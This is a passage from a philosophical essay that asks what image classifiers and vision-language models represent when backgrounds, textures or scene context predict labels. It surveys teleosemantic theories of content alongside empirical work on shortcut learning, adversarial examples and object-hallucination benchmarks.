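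If an annotator mistakes a plastic cow for a real one, the label *y* is 1, and the weights change just as they would have for a real cow that looked the same. Training seems to have selected for agreement with the labels, and for detecting cows only insofar as the labels were right. Someone who thinks the network represents *cow* can answer that annotators used the label because they saw cows, so cows partly explain why agreeing with it lowered the error. That seems fair when mistakes are rare. But if annotators labelled every plastic cow "cow", nothing in the training would favor *cow* over *cow or plastic cow*.

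Grass can be a rival to *cow* as the unit's content even when all the labels are right. Suppose the invented unit was trained on its 1,000 images. A perfect cow detector would match all 1,000 labels, while a perfect grass detector would match 950 and fail on the 50 images that show one without the other. The trained unit still gets 30 of those 50 wrong, but a teleosemanticist can say that training selected it for detecting cows, though it doesn't yet do so perfectly. This is a reason to prefer *cow* that the probabilities didn't provide.

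Without those 50 images, both detectors would match every label, and the network would come to rely on whichever feature, or mixture of the two, was easier to reach from its starting weights. We could no longer say that training selected for cows rather than grass.

### Frogs, toads and the kimu

Philosophers discussed this difficulty in frogs long before it came up for classifiers. A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, and they disagree about whether its visual state represents flies, food or small dark moving things. Fodor objected that selection can't settle the matter, because if all the small dark things that flew past ancestral frogs were flies, detecting flies and detecting small dark things would have fed them equally well. Kenneth Aizawa, in a comment on Gualtiero's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, adds that a frog may get its flies by representing moving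 black dots, because snapping at dots catches flies often enough.

In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga distinguishes two problems. The distality problem, in this case, is whether the state represents the insect or the light the insect reflects. The other is which property of the insect the state represents, such as being food or being black. The grass in a photograph of a cow raises the same kind of question because it could also explain why the state lowered the error, even though it is neither a property of the cow nor a link in the causal chain from the cow to the state.

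Ruth Millikan works out what a state represents by looking at the system that uses it, which she calls the consumer. In a frog this is the prey-catching system, which feeds the frog only if there is food where it snaps, so she takes the state to mean *frog food*. Artiga explains that she holds the state fixed and asks what else the consumer needed to succeed, which excludes the light on the frog's retina. He doesn't think this method decides among *fly*, *nutritious* and *small*, all of which helped the consumer succeed.

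The consumer of a classifier's cow state would be the later layers, which turn it into an answer. When the state was on and these layers answered "cow", their success in training depended on whether the label was "cow". The pixels and any grass in the image mattered only by switching the state on. So even a state that only grass ever triggered could mean something like *labelled "cow"*, and it would be false when an empty meadow triggered it. It is harder to show that the state means *cow*. A frog that catches a pellet stays hungry whatever anyone calls the pellet, but a classifier that answers "cow" to a plastic cow lowers its error if the annotator also labelled it "cow".

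Karen Neander looks instead at the mechanism that produces the state. Garson explains her theory with the example of a toad in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* Worms activate certain cells in the toad's midbrain. If a mechanism has the function of activating those cells in response to a certain kind of thing, the cells represent that kind of thing. Neander takes this to be a small elongated object moving parallel to its longest axis, which describes how worms look and move, not their food value. By the same reasoning, if training shaped a state to respond to green texture, the state represents green texture. The state is therefore not in error when it activates in the empty meadow or stays off at the beach.

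A story by the philosopher Paul Pietroski, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the disagreement. Creatures called kimu are color-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state so much that they climb a hill every morning to see red things, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps them away from the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf around, even though living kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognize one. Millikan accepts this consequence, but Pietroski thinks the state means *red*, since the kimu would happily join a crowd of snorf around a red flag.

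A classifier that relies on grass is much like the kimu, with grass in place of red and the label "cow" in place of safety from snorf. Showing that grass alone triggers the state is the equivalent of planting the red flag. Millikan and Neander could agree about the result and still disagree about whether the state had made a mistake. Neander's answer seems better for a state that only grass triggers, because Millikan's would let a state represent cows, or at least things labelled "cow", merely because people had trained it on those labels with some success, even if its responses had little to do with the animals.

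Neander's theory has more trouble ruling out pixels as what a state represents, because a mechanism that has the function of responding to worms also has the function of responding to worm-shaped patterns on the retina. She proposed that the state represents the worm if the pattern carries information about the worm but the worm doesn't carry information about the pattern. Garson prefers an answer from Dretske that relies on learning. A kangaroo rat that detects rattlesnakes by sight and sound can learn to detect them by smell too, so no fixed list of sensory patterns describes what its internal state for snakes responds to over its life.

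Barry Loewer objected that an animal stops learning when it dies, so the list of signs it responds to is then complete. A frozen network's list is complete from its first day of use. Garson would reply that a mechanism's function is to respond to whatever signs learning recruits, not to that particular list. Gradient descent also recruits signs, but as signs of the label.

### What the labellers had in mind

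Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, argue that looking inside a network is the wrong way to find out what its outputs mean. Nobody can discover why a dollar bill is valuable by examining its threads, because its value comes from how people use it. They think content also depends largely on a system's history and surroundings. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that learns from old loan records to classify applicants as high or low risk. They adapt Saul Kripke's view that a name refers to whatever someone first gave it to, and that later speakers inherit this reference from earlier ones. In their version, training takes the place of the original naming.

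Suppose Pat, who prepares the records, wrongly labels three customers "high risk". If training ties the network to the property that all the cases with this label share, its output means *high risk or one of these three people*. If training instead ties it to the property Pat intended to mark, its output means *high risk*. Appealing to intentions would also make the cow classifier's output mean *cow*, even if a few plastic cows fooled its annotators. It would exclude grass from that meaning, because no annotator meant to mark grass.

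Fodor's objection to Dretske's teacher applies here, since the content comes from what someone else already means. It matters less to Cappelen and Dever, who aren't trying to explain content from scratch. They would choose between such rules by asking which interpretation gives the system's users the most knowledge. They accept that the answer can vary with what those users want, so the same network might mean different things at two banks.

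They use functions more narrowly, to explain how an output attributes high risk to an applicant instead of just mentioning the applicant and the property. They leave open whether the function comes from the designers' intentions, from whatever counts as survival for the system, or from what people and the system do together. The choice would matter for a cow classifier. Its designers wanted it to find cows, and a farmer who counts cattle with it needs real ones, but its weights survived training because its outputs matched the labels. A theory meant to explain where content comes from in the first place can't take the function from anyone's intentions. That seems to leave survival, which would make the classifier's function to match the labels.

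### By whose standard is it a mistake?

In the LessWrong dialogue, Steve also argues that a language model may be making no mistake by its own standard when it writes that the earth is flat, because its training rewarded it only for predicting the next word, and those words may be the correct prediction. He compares the model with Wikipedia, which misrepresents things only through its readers.

This is a good reason not to treat every false sentence as a malfunction, but a weaker reason to think that nothing inside the model can be wrong. Training may have preserved a state for horses because it helped predict words like "mane". If that state activates in a passage about a cow and makes "mane" more likely where the text has "udder", it has failed to perform the function that training preserved it for. But that function may only have been to track talk about horses, rather than horses themselves.

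One commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* would judge error by the predictions a state leads to, without appealing to functions. Suppose seeing a cow at night activates someone's "horse" neuron. If they then confidently expect a flashlight to reveal a horse, they are wrong. But if they think brown fur and black-and-white spots are equally likely, the neuron may mean *horse or cow at night*. The commenter wanted a standard that also covers things with no bearing on survival, such as the difference between a star and a comet.

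Under this proposal, researchers can activate a state and measure what else the model then predicts. The proposal helps less with an ordinary image classifier, which only labels the animal and predicts nothing else about it. It also assumes that the predictions already have contents, such as *brown fur*, which a theory of content would have to explain too. This is less of a problem for next-word predictions, because anyone can check which word came next without interpreting the model, but they are predictions about text. Like conceptual role theories, the proposal makes content depend on what a state leads to, so its defenders have to specify which consequences count.

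Another commenter pointed out that if none of our ancestors ever saw a cow at night, selection never worked against responding to one as if it were a horse. This commenter suggested looking at future selection. If a friend points out the horns and the state stops responding to cows, its earlier response counts as an error. On that proposal, a network can't make mistakes if nobody will ever train it again.

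### A network without a history

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact duplicate of a person. This Swampman would behave like the original, but neither evolution nor learning shaped it, so on the usual teleosemantic theories its states represent nothing. The equivalent for networks would be one whose weights came from a random-number generator and happened to match those of a trained cow classifier. Both networks would give the same answer to every image, but on these theories only the trained one could be wrong about a cow, because only its states represent anything.

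Landau and Keren describe a response by Nicholas Shea, who allows that learning and design, as well as evolution, can supply functions. He accepts that Swampman would have no settled content at first, but thinks it would acquire some as feedback stabilized its successful behavior. The random network could acquire content in the same way if someone trained it further, but not if its weights stayed frozen.

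Such a coincidence will never happen in practice, but Cappelen and Dever describe a more realistic case. Engineers take a network that recognizes photographs of Pacific black ducks and adjust its weights using only a description of the typical coloring of eider ducks. The new network labels eider photographs reliably, though it was never trained on any. Cappelen and Dever leave open whether its outputs are about eiders. If they are, a state can get its content without training on examples, perhaps from the engineers' intentions or from what the network can now do.

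### Training in stages

Cappelen and Dever also imagine a bank that trains a network to predict which borrowers will default, and later retrains it to minimize the money that its wrong answers cost. The retrained network makes more mistakes about who will default but loses the bank less money. If its "yes" still means *safe from default*, retraining made it less accurate, but if "yes" now means *safe from costly default*, the answers that looked like additional mistakes are correct. Developers commonly train a language model to predict text and then train it again to give answers that people rate highly, which raises the same question of whether retraining changes what a network's outputs mean.

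On some versions of teleosemantics, recent selection determines function, so an emu's wings no longer have the function of flight. The later objective would then determine the function of any state it helped to shape or preserve. A state that the later training neither used nor changed might lose its function, like the emu's wings, even if it still responded to the same inputs. Retraining on ratings also weakens Steve's argument, because a model that says the earth is flat will now usually get a lower score. But raters can reward a falsehood they believe, just as annotators can mislabel a plastic cow.

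In the last stage of their story, the bank trains the network only on the bank's overall financial health. Cappelen and Dever doubt that the network's "yes" simply means *good for the bank's finances*. If a human adviser said he looked for loans that were good for the bank's finances, we would think he was withholding his method. He must look for some other feature of the applications, and the goal only explains why he looks for it. This counts against inferring a network's content from its training objective, including the objective of matching the label "cow". That objective may explain why a network responds to grass, but it doesn't follow that the response is about cows.

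## What do image classifiers detect when the background predicts the label?

People mostly photograph things where they are usually found, so the background of a photograph helps to predict its label. Training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, even one that isn't part of the object. Since 2018, researchers have measured how much classifiers rely on backgrounds, mainly by testing them on images of familiar things in unusual places.

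### Animals in unfamiliar places

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave photographs of cows to a commercial recognition service. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", all correct. For another seaside picture, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". These pictures were hand-picked illustrations, but Beery and colleagues also ran an experiment with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement.

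Researchers used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest and trained a network on images from ten of them. They tested it on images taken on other days at those ten locations and on images from nine locations not used in training. The region and its species were the same in both tests. The network's top label was wrong for 19% of the images from familiar locations and 41% of those from new ones.

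When Beery and colleagues trained and tested a network on only the rectangle around each animal, the error rate fell to 8% in familiar places and 20% in new ones. Cropping halved the gap in percentage points, but the error rate was still more than twice as high in new places. A rectangle leaves some background around the animal, and a new location can also bring a different camera, angle and lighting. The experiment shows that the network's accuracy depended on the place, but not which aspect of the place mattered.

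Later models may work better at new locations. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) tested two methods that use large general-purpose models without training them on the camera-trap categories. They performed about as well as the best method trained on labelled camera-trap images, both at locations included in that training and at new ones.

### Moving the object and nothing else

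In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds to isolate the effect of the background. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and covered nine broad categories, such as dog, insect and vehicle. In one set of pictures, each object's new background came from another image in the same category. In another set, the background came from a category chosen at random.

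Comparing these two sets with each other is fairer than comparing either with the original photographs, because cutting and pasting itself lowers accuracy. One network got 96.2% of the originals right, but only 82.3% of the pasted pictures with matching backgrounds and 76.3% of those with random ones. Only the six-point gap between the pasted sets measures its reliance on the right kind of background. That gap was between 6 and 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and between 13 and 22 for networks trained on the nine categories alone.

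Some backgrounds had much larger effects than these averages. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found a background that made a network answer with the background's category. One insect background did this for about half of the objects that weren't insects. Xiao and colleagues searched for the most misleading backgrounds, so the 87.5% figure is a poor guide to how often a network goes wrong in ordinary use.

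Networks trained on backgrounds alone, with the objects removed, labelled 40–50% of images correctly, when guessing would get 11%. Among networks trained on whole images, the more accurate ones tended to be better at labelling backgrounds alone, but they lost less accuracy when the background didn't match the object. A network can extract more information from the background and still give the object more weight when the two disagree. How much a network's states reveal about a background such as grass is therefore a poor guide to how far that background determines its answer.

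Recent experiments make the comparison stricter. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs two pictures only if they show the same object at the same size and position, so that the object's pixels are identical. A plain background isn't necessarily neutral. One of the networks that Xiao and colleagues tested failed to recognize an insect on solid black. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) therefore shows each isolated object on black, on white and on random noise.

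### Four contents that fit the same training images

Suppose that in a network's training images every waterbird is over water and every landbird is over land. Consider an internal state that is either on or off, depending only on the type of bird and the type of background. There are four combinations of bird and background, and so sixteen possible patterns of response. Training covers only two of the combinations, and if the state is on for every waterbird it contains and off for every landbird, four patterns remain:

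| Candidate content | Waterbird on water | Landbird on land | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | on | off | on | off |
| Water background | on | off | off | on |
| Waterbird on water | on | off | off | off |
| Waterbird or water background | on | off | on | on |

All four match every training label, so the labels can't distinguish between them. The last two columns cover images with swapped backgrounds, and no two rows agree on both. Both swaps are necessary because a network that recognizes waterbirds on land might have a state that comes on only for waterbirds, or one that also comes on for any stretch of water.

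*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a data set of this kind, Waterbirds, made by pasting photographs of birds onto scenes of land or water. Bird type and background are strongly but not perfectly correlated, and 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. After ordinary training, a network labelled every training image correctly, including those 56, and got 97.3% right on new images with the same mix of birds and backgrounds. But it got only 60% right on the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background.

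This is a problem for the argument that training selects for the animal over its background as long as the training images include some exceptions. The network learned to label the 56 exceptions in its training images, but it didn't learn to recognize new birds of the same sort reliably. It may have relied on water for most of the images and memorized details of the rest. If so, the exceptions affected the weights without giving any state the function of detecting waterbirds wherever they are.

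Sagawa and colleagues also tried stopping the training early. The network then got 93.8% of new images right on average but only 6.7% of those in its worst group. Guessing between the two labels would get about half right, so the network was presumably relying on the background almost every time.

### Training against the background

Ordinary training minimizes the average error, to which 56 images out of 4,795 contribute very little. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimized the error of the worst group,

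max over *g* of (average error on the training images in group *g*),

where *g* ranges over the four combinations of bird and background. A large error on waterbirds over land can no longer hide behind small errors elsewhere.

But if a network fits every training image, its error is close to zero in all four groups, and the new rule has almost nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to prevent a perfect fit as well. With early stopping, accuracy in the worst group was 6.7% under ordinary training and 86.0% under the new rule. With a strong penalty on large weights, it was 21.3% under ordinary training and 84.6% under the new rule. Average accuracy barely changed.

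The method works only if someone specifies in advance which groups matter, which requires already knowing that water isn't what makes a bird a waterbird. A causal theorist can accept the result despite Fodor's objection to the role of the teacher in Dretske's account, as long as the network's responses after training determine the content and the engineers' knowledge only explains how the network came to respond that way.

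As another remedy, Xiao and colleagues trained a network on pictures with random backgrounds. This raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 17.3 percentage points, and the resulting network was poor at predicting the label from the background alone. It also did worse on ordinary photographs, where the background is evidence of the label. People also use context to recognize objects, so a network that ignored it completely would be less like a person in that respect.

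A classifier that no longer relies on water doesn't necessarily detect waterbirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare group of Waterbirds images without changing the group's definition. Most earlier training methods then became noticeably less accurate in the worst group, though the paper's own method held up. A state could respond correctly in all four columns of the table because it responds to the plumage of a few species. A swap can distinguish between candidate contents only if they differ in what the experimenter has varied.

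### Texture and shape

A network can also rely on the wrong feature of the object itself, such as a bird's plumage, rather than on the background. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images in which an object's shape and surface texture pointed to different categories. The best known has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A standard network's top answers were "Indian elephant" (63.9%), "indri" (a lemur) and "black swan". People tend to classify such images by shape. When Geirhos and Michaelis trained the same type of network on a stylized version of ImageNet, it too came to rely on shape.

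Others have questioned the test. The texture in these pictures covers the whole image, including the area around the object, so it takes up far more pixels than the outline. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) whitened the area around the object and gradually restored its texture, and the network's preference for texture rose as it returned. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that the textures also contained color and fragments of shape, and that the icons shown to the human participants may have encouraged them to match shapes.

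These seem to be good objections to the claim that networks prefer texture in general. The network's answer, "Indian elephant", shows only which cue had more influence, given how strong each cue was in that picture. The same caution applies to pasted backgrounds, because they often fill more of the image than the object does.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, treat many such failures as cases of one problem. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes a thing belong to the category. Water is a shortcut for waterbirds, and a surface texture may be one for elephants. Geirhos and colleagues point out that researchers in animal psychology and education know of related problems. For example, a student might pass an exam by learning the wording of old questions. Such a student may still have concepts,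 so relying on a shortcut isn't enough to show that a system has none.

### Newer image models

Many current systems classify images with CLIP, SigLIP 2 or a similar model trained on captioned images. The model turns the image and each possible label into vectors and picks the label whose vector is closest to the image's. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) tested both models on videos that show a person doing one activity against the background of another. Given one frame and 400 labels, CLIP picked the person's action 4.3% of the time and the activity that matched the background 15.1% of the time. SigLIP 2 did about the same. When the background came from a weather forecast, 89% of the answers were "presenting weather forecast". However, a single frame may not show what the person is doing, so this test makes the models unusually likely to rely on the background.

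Backgrounds affect how classifiers label objects as well as actions. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) averaged CLIP's answers over all images with the same type of background. For railway tracks, the top answers were "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car".

Classifiers built from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise, seem to rely on the background even more than conventional classifiers do. Such a classifier adds noise to an image, tries to reconstruct the image once for each candidate label, and chooses the label that gives the smallest total error over all the pixels. If most of the pixels are background, most of the error comes from the background. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) compared one with a more conventional classifier and found it considerably more sensitive to background changes. Removing the background didn't fully restore its accuracy,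 which reached 81.3%, compared with 97.1% for the conventional one.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) offers a clue to how the background affects models like CLIP. The vector for a whole image is close to the sum of a vector for the object and a vector for the background. Writing these as **f** and **b**, we have **h** ≈ **f** + **b**. The score along a direction **v** for some label is then roughly

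**v · h** ≈ **v · f** + **v · b**,

so the object and the background make separate contributions. A beach could lower the score for "cow" without changing what the cow itself contributes. The paper uses this structure, together with synthetic images, to train the model to produce vectors that vary less with the background. If the sum is a good approximation, a wrong label doesn't show that the network failed to register the animal. It may have registered the animal and then let the beach outweigh it.

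### Patterns that people can't see

We can see water and grass and know that neither is part of an animal, but some of the features that networks use are harder to judge. An adversarial image is an image altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network confidently gives it the wrong label. Researchers at first suspected that such images exploited random noise that the network had learned from its training set.

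Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued instead that the alterations involve patterns that predict the labels of ordinary photographs but are fragile and mean nothing to people. Networks they trained only on adversarial images did well on ordinary ones, which would be hard to explain if the alterations were noise. When they removed the fragile patterns from the training images, networks became harder to fool but less accurate.

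Predictive patterns can't explain every adversarial sample. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes samples whose alteration adds or removes a predictive pattern from those whose alteration only exploits a blind spot in one particular set of weights.

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks whether the predictive patterns are real features of things. He thinks the usual choice between signal and noise leaves out artifacts, which are useful for prediction but come partly from the instrument. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light was, but there was no flare in the scene. When Buckner lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. Seeing the shape was then a perfect sign that he was cycling through that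 forest, even though the shape wasn't a feature of the forest.

A pattern can be invisible to people without being an artifact. Many birds have an additional type of color receptor and can see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Those contrasts may matter a great deal to another bird. A network might similarly respond to a real feature of an animal's coat that we have never noticed, and some of what we count as its errors might be responses to such features.

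Buckner proposes three ways to tell the cases apart:

- Find out which choices in a network's design produce which kinds of pattern, as engineers did for the checkerboard marks that some image generators used to leave.
- See whether very different methods find the same pattern in the same data.
- Where possible, change the pattern and see whether anything else changes. Taking a pill for the aura does nothing to the forest.

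He admits that what counts as an artifact depends partly on our purposes, since a film director may add lens flares deliberately.

His question matters to a theory of content, but answering it wouldn't settle what a state means. Even if a fragile pattern turned out to be a real feature of cows' coats, the state might represent that pattern rather than cows, just as a state might represent water rather than waterbirds. The aura indicated the forest as reliably as smoke indicates fire, but few people would say that it was about the forest.

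Buckner also discusses an experiment by Zhou and Firestone (2019), who showed people adversarial images and asked them to guess how a computer would label each one. Their accuracy was well above chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks respond to appearances much as people do, but cannot distinguish what a thing looks like from what it is. Jones can make that distinction, and he does so when he walks up to the fence.

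### Proxies for concepts

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, thinks that we should be slow to credit networks with concepts, but that statistics alone doesn't capture what is special about networks. He suggests that networks develop "functional concept proxies". Something in a network is such a proxy, relative to a set of tasks, if it plays the same causal role in those tasks as a concept would, but fails to play that role in some other task. The Waterbirds network fits this description well, because something in it plays the role of a concept of waterbirds when the birds are over water, but does so much less reliably when they aren't.

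Boge's main example is a network that generates pictures. Bau and colleagues (2018) found units in it that were active where the network was drawing trees, and when they switched these units off, the trees disappeared from the pictures. The units therefore had some of the causal role of a concept. But other units put greyish-violet smudges into pictures of bedrooms. Boge argues that no person would come to connect beds with smudges, because a concept has links to other meaningful concepts. He concludes that the network had probably learned only which pixels tend to go together.

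The definition alone isn't enough here, because human concepts also fail in some tasks, as Jones's did in the dark. Boge relies on the kind of failure. His point has some force for smudges, though a painter with a dirty brush can leave smudges on a picture of a bed without lacking the concept of a bed. It has less force for backgrounds, because people connect ducks with water too, and both are meaningful. Calling a state a proxy for the concept of a waterbird describes what the state does in the usual cases, where all four rows of the table agree, but doesn't establish which row gives its content.

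Boge's title alludes to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around him. Researchers use the name for networks that succeed by relying on quirks of their data. Boge also worries about networks that succeed by finding a real pattern that holds up on new data but that no human has a concept for. We might then trust their predictions without knowing what they are based on.

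### Do the states represent only numbers?

One could avoid choosing between birds and backgrounds by denying that a network's states are about either. The philosopher Frances Egan holds that a computing system's states really represent only the inputs and outputs of the mathematical function it computes. On her view, saying that a state represents edges or cows adds a convenient gloss that relates the mathematics to our interests.

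In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, Facchin replies that mathematical contents are no easier to pin down than ordinary ones. He imagines a device that takes two symbols, each either @ or #, and returns @ if both are @ and # otherwise. The device computes "and" if @ stands for "true", but "or" if @ stands for "false". Connecting it to more devices doesn't settle which one it computes, because one can always swap "true" and "false" throughout the system.

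Facchin also argues that mathematical contents can't explain certain mistakes. An adversarial image made to fool one network will often fool another into giving the same wrong label, even if the two differ in design and weights. The error is the same while the numbers inside the networks differ, so the numbers don't seem to explain it. Researchers such as Ilyas, and Zhou and Firestone, explain these mistakes by referring to features of objects or to what objects look like, and he takes these to be ordinary contents.

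Errors caused by backgrounds might make his point more simply. Every network for which Xiao and colleagues report the comparison was less accurate on random backgrounds, whatever its design. We would explain this by where people photograph insects and dogs, not by the weights of any particular network. But in this explanation the surroundings of insects cause the networks' errors, and it could be correct even if no state in any network represented those surroundings.

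Egan uses facts about the environment in her explanations but doesn't treat them as part of what a state represents. Facchin doubts that these facts will help, because adversarial images can also fool networks trained on different sets of photographs. But different sets can contain the same regularities, and Ilyas and colleagues' explanation suggests that they do. Facchin seems right that the numbers inside one network don't explain an error that many networks share, but his argument doesn't show that the regularities that explain the error are part of what the networks' states mean.

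## How do misleading scenes and texts change what vision-language models report?

An image classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so when it labels a picture of a cow on a beach "seashore", it may still have detected the cow. With a vision-language model, we can ask directly whether the picture contains a cow. We can also ask about things that aren't there, to test for false alarms like Jones's as well as misses. But the model's answers may depend on much more than the picture, and the words that come with it can be misleading too.

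### Objects that don't fit the scene

Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) began *ORIC* with a small pilot. They took 50 questions from POPE, an older test that asks whether a photograph contains a certain object. The correct answer was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the rest. They kept every photograph and correct answer but changed the object in the question so that the scene suggested the wrong answer. For a photograph of a baseball field that contained both a baseball bat and a vehicle, they asked about the vehicle instead of the bat. For a rural scene with a cow but no truck or sheep, they asked about a sheep instead of a truck.

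The four models Li and colleagues tested, including GPT-5, answered 96–100% of the original questions correctly but only 56–60% of the new ones, where guessing would get 50%. Li and colleagues mostly report macro F1, the average of a score for each of the two possible answers. An answer's score drops when the model gives that answer wrongly or fails to give it when it is correct. On this measure, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, fell from 98 on the original questions to about 58 on the new ones.

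Li and colleagues attribute the whole drop to the mismatch between object and scene, since the photographs didn't change, but that seems too strong because the object in the question did change. A vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may be harder to see than a bat, and a cow looks more like a sheep than like a truck. A model that reports a sheep may have been misled by the pasture, or it may have mistaken the cow for a sheep, as Jones mistook a cow for a horse. With 50 questions, a single answer also changes the score by two percentage points.

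Li and colleagues' main test, ORIC-Bench, has 2,000 questions, chosen to be hard, about photographs from COCO, a large collection in which people have labelled the objects. They found objects that were present but unexpected by taking the smaller half of the objects in a photograph, telling GPT-5 only the names of the larger ones, and keeping the small objects that it guessed were absent. They found objects that were absent but plausible by looking up the most similar photograph in the collection and using CLIP to select the absent objects that matched it best. They checked 300 questions by hand and found faults in only 2%, though they rated the mismatch as borderline in 125.

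Qwen3-VL-8B did best on ORIC-Bench, with a macro F1 of 79.55, and GPT-5 got 78.61. Both had scored about 88 on POPE. Choosing harder objects does seem to lower scores. Qwen3-VL-8B recognized 83% of the objects present when they were chosen at random, but 74% when they were unexpected in the scene. It correctly denied 97% of absent objects chosen at random, but 84% of plausible ones. ORIC-Bench also has more small objects than POPE, but this can't fully explain the lower scores, because the models recognized a smaller share of objects of every size. For large objects, GPT-5's rate fell from 94% on POPE to 84% on ORIC-Bench.

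We can't conclude much from the ranking, for two reasons. GPT-5 may have been at a disadvantage, because it helped to choose the questions and Li and colleagues kept exactly the objects that it had failed to guess from the rest of the scene. GPT-5 also dates from August 2025 and has had several successors, so its score doesn't show how well the best current models would do.

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 more questions of the same kind, using photographs that weren't in the test. The model produced several answers to each question, with its reasoning, and the training favored the correct ones. Its macro F1 rose to 82.79. It now correctly denied 90% of absent objects, up from 85%, and recognized 76% of present ones, up from 75%. Since recognition didn't fall, the model hadn't just become more likely to say "no". It also improved on AMBER, another test of what a picture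 contains, but hardly at all on a test with optical illusions and diagrams. Asking the original model to reason step by step lowered its score slightly.

### When the likely answer is wrong

In Li and colleagues' leading example, GPT-5 found the computer mouse in a picture of an office but missed a prominent train. They suggest that a model combines visual evidence from the object's location with expectations based on the rest of the scene, and that its answer follows those expectations when the visual evidence is weak.

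A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that an office makes a train 99 to 1 unlikely, and that the visual evidence favors a train 20 to 1, which means that these pixels are twenty times as probable if there is a train as if there isn't. By Bayes's rule, we multiply the odds:

1/99 × 20 = 20/99.

Odds of 20 to 99 are a probability of 20/119, or about 17%. Someone who reasoned perfectly from these numbers would answer that there was no train, and would be right about five times out of six in ordinary photographs of offices. In natural logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum, −4.6 + 3.0 = −1.6, where the scene contributes −4.6 and the train contributes 3.0. The contributions of object and background add up in roughly the same way in models like CLIP.

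The probability of a train was 1% based on the scene alone and rose to 17% with the visual evidence, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't show this increase because it is "no" in both cases. As with the cow on the beach, the model may have registered the object even when its answer is wrong.

This calculation justifies an error only when the visual evidence is weak, though. If the train is large and clear, the evidence might favor it 10,000 to 1, and its probability would then be about 99% even in an office. A model that misses a train in plain view has either failed to extract the evidence or given the scene too much weight. The 99 to 1 odds also come from ordinary photographs, whereas Li and colleagues looked for unexpected objects and made "yes" the correct answer to half of their questions. An expectation that makes a model more accurate in ordinary use will therefore lower its score on their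 test.

This is perhaps the most favorable account of such errors for someone who thinks the model has a concept of trains. Like Jones, the model would have misapplied a concept because its evidence was poor. But the calculation assumes the model is estimating the probability of a *train*. An office setting would also make a *train on a track* less likely, so the calculation can't show which of the two the state means.

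### What one object tells a model about its scene

An office setting can make a model less likely to report a train only if the model has learned which objects go with which places. In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) tested this knowledge in reverse by showing two models a single object on a grey background and asking where it came from. They used 2,392 objects from photographs of eight kinds of scene, such as kitchens, bedrooms, forests and coasts.

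Both models named the scene correctly about 97% of the time when given the full photograph. When given only the object, LLaVA 1.5 was right 59% of the time and InternVL3.5 53%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many of the wrong answers were sensible, since a chair might come from several rooms. Both models reach about 85% if we also count as correct any scene in which the object appeared somewhere in the collection. They did best with objects that occur mostly in one kind of scene, are common in that scene and fill much of the picture.

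The experiment shows that a model's link between stoves and kitchens needn't depend on naming the object. When LLaVA misidentified the object, it still got the scene right 42% of the time, compared with 66% when it identified the object correctly. For InternVL the figures were 31% and 60%. Something about a stove's appearance can suggest a kitchen even when the model can't tell that it is a stove. The experiment doesn't settle whether the link is part of what a stove state means.

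The two models also differed in whether the scene helped them name the object. LLaVA named 62% of objects correctly in the full photograph and 71% against a grey background, so the scene lowered its accuracy. InternVL named 91% in the full photograph and 76% against grey, but the design may have inflated its score in the full photograph. Each question offered eight possible objects, and the seven wrong ones were typical of the seven other scenes. A model that recognized a kitchen could have picked the only kitchen object on the list without recognizing the stove.

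Vilas and colleagues also compared the models' activations at the object's position in the image, with and without the background. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.57 for LLaVA and 0.68 for InternVL, so removing the background changed the activations considerably even where the pixels stayed the same. Someone looking for a "stove state" at that position will find a state that also varies with the kitchen. One direction in the activation space may follow the stove while others follow the room, so this variation doesn't mean that the state is partly about kitchens.

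### How often the scene misleads

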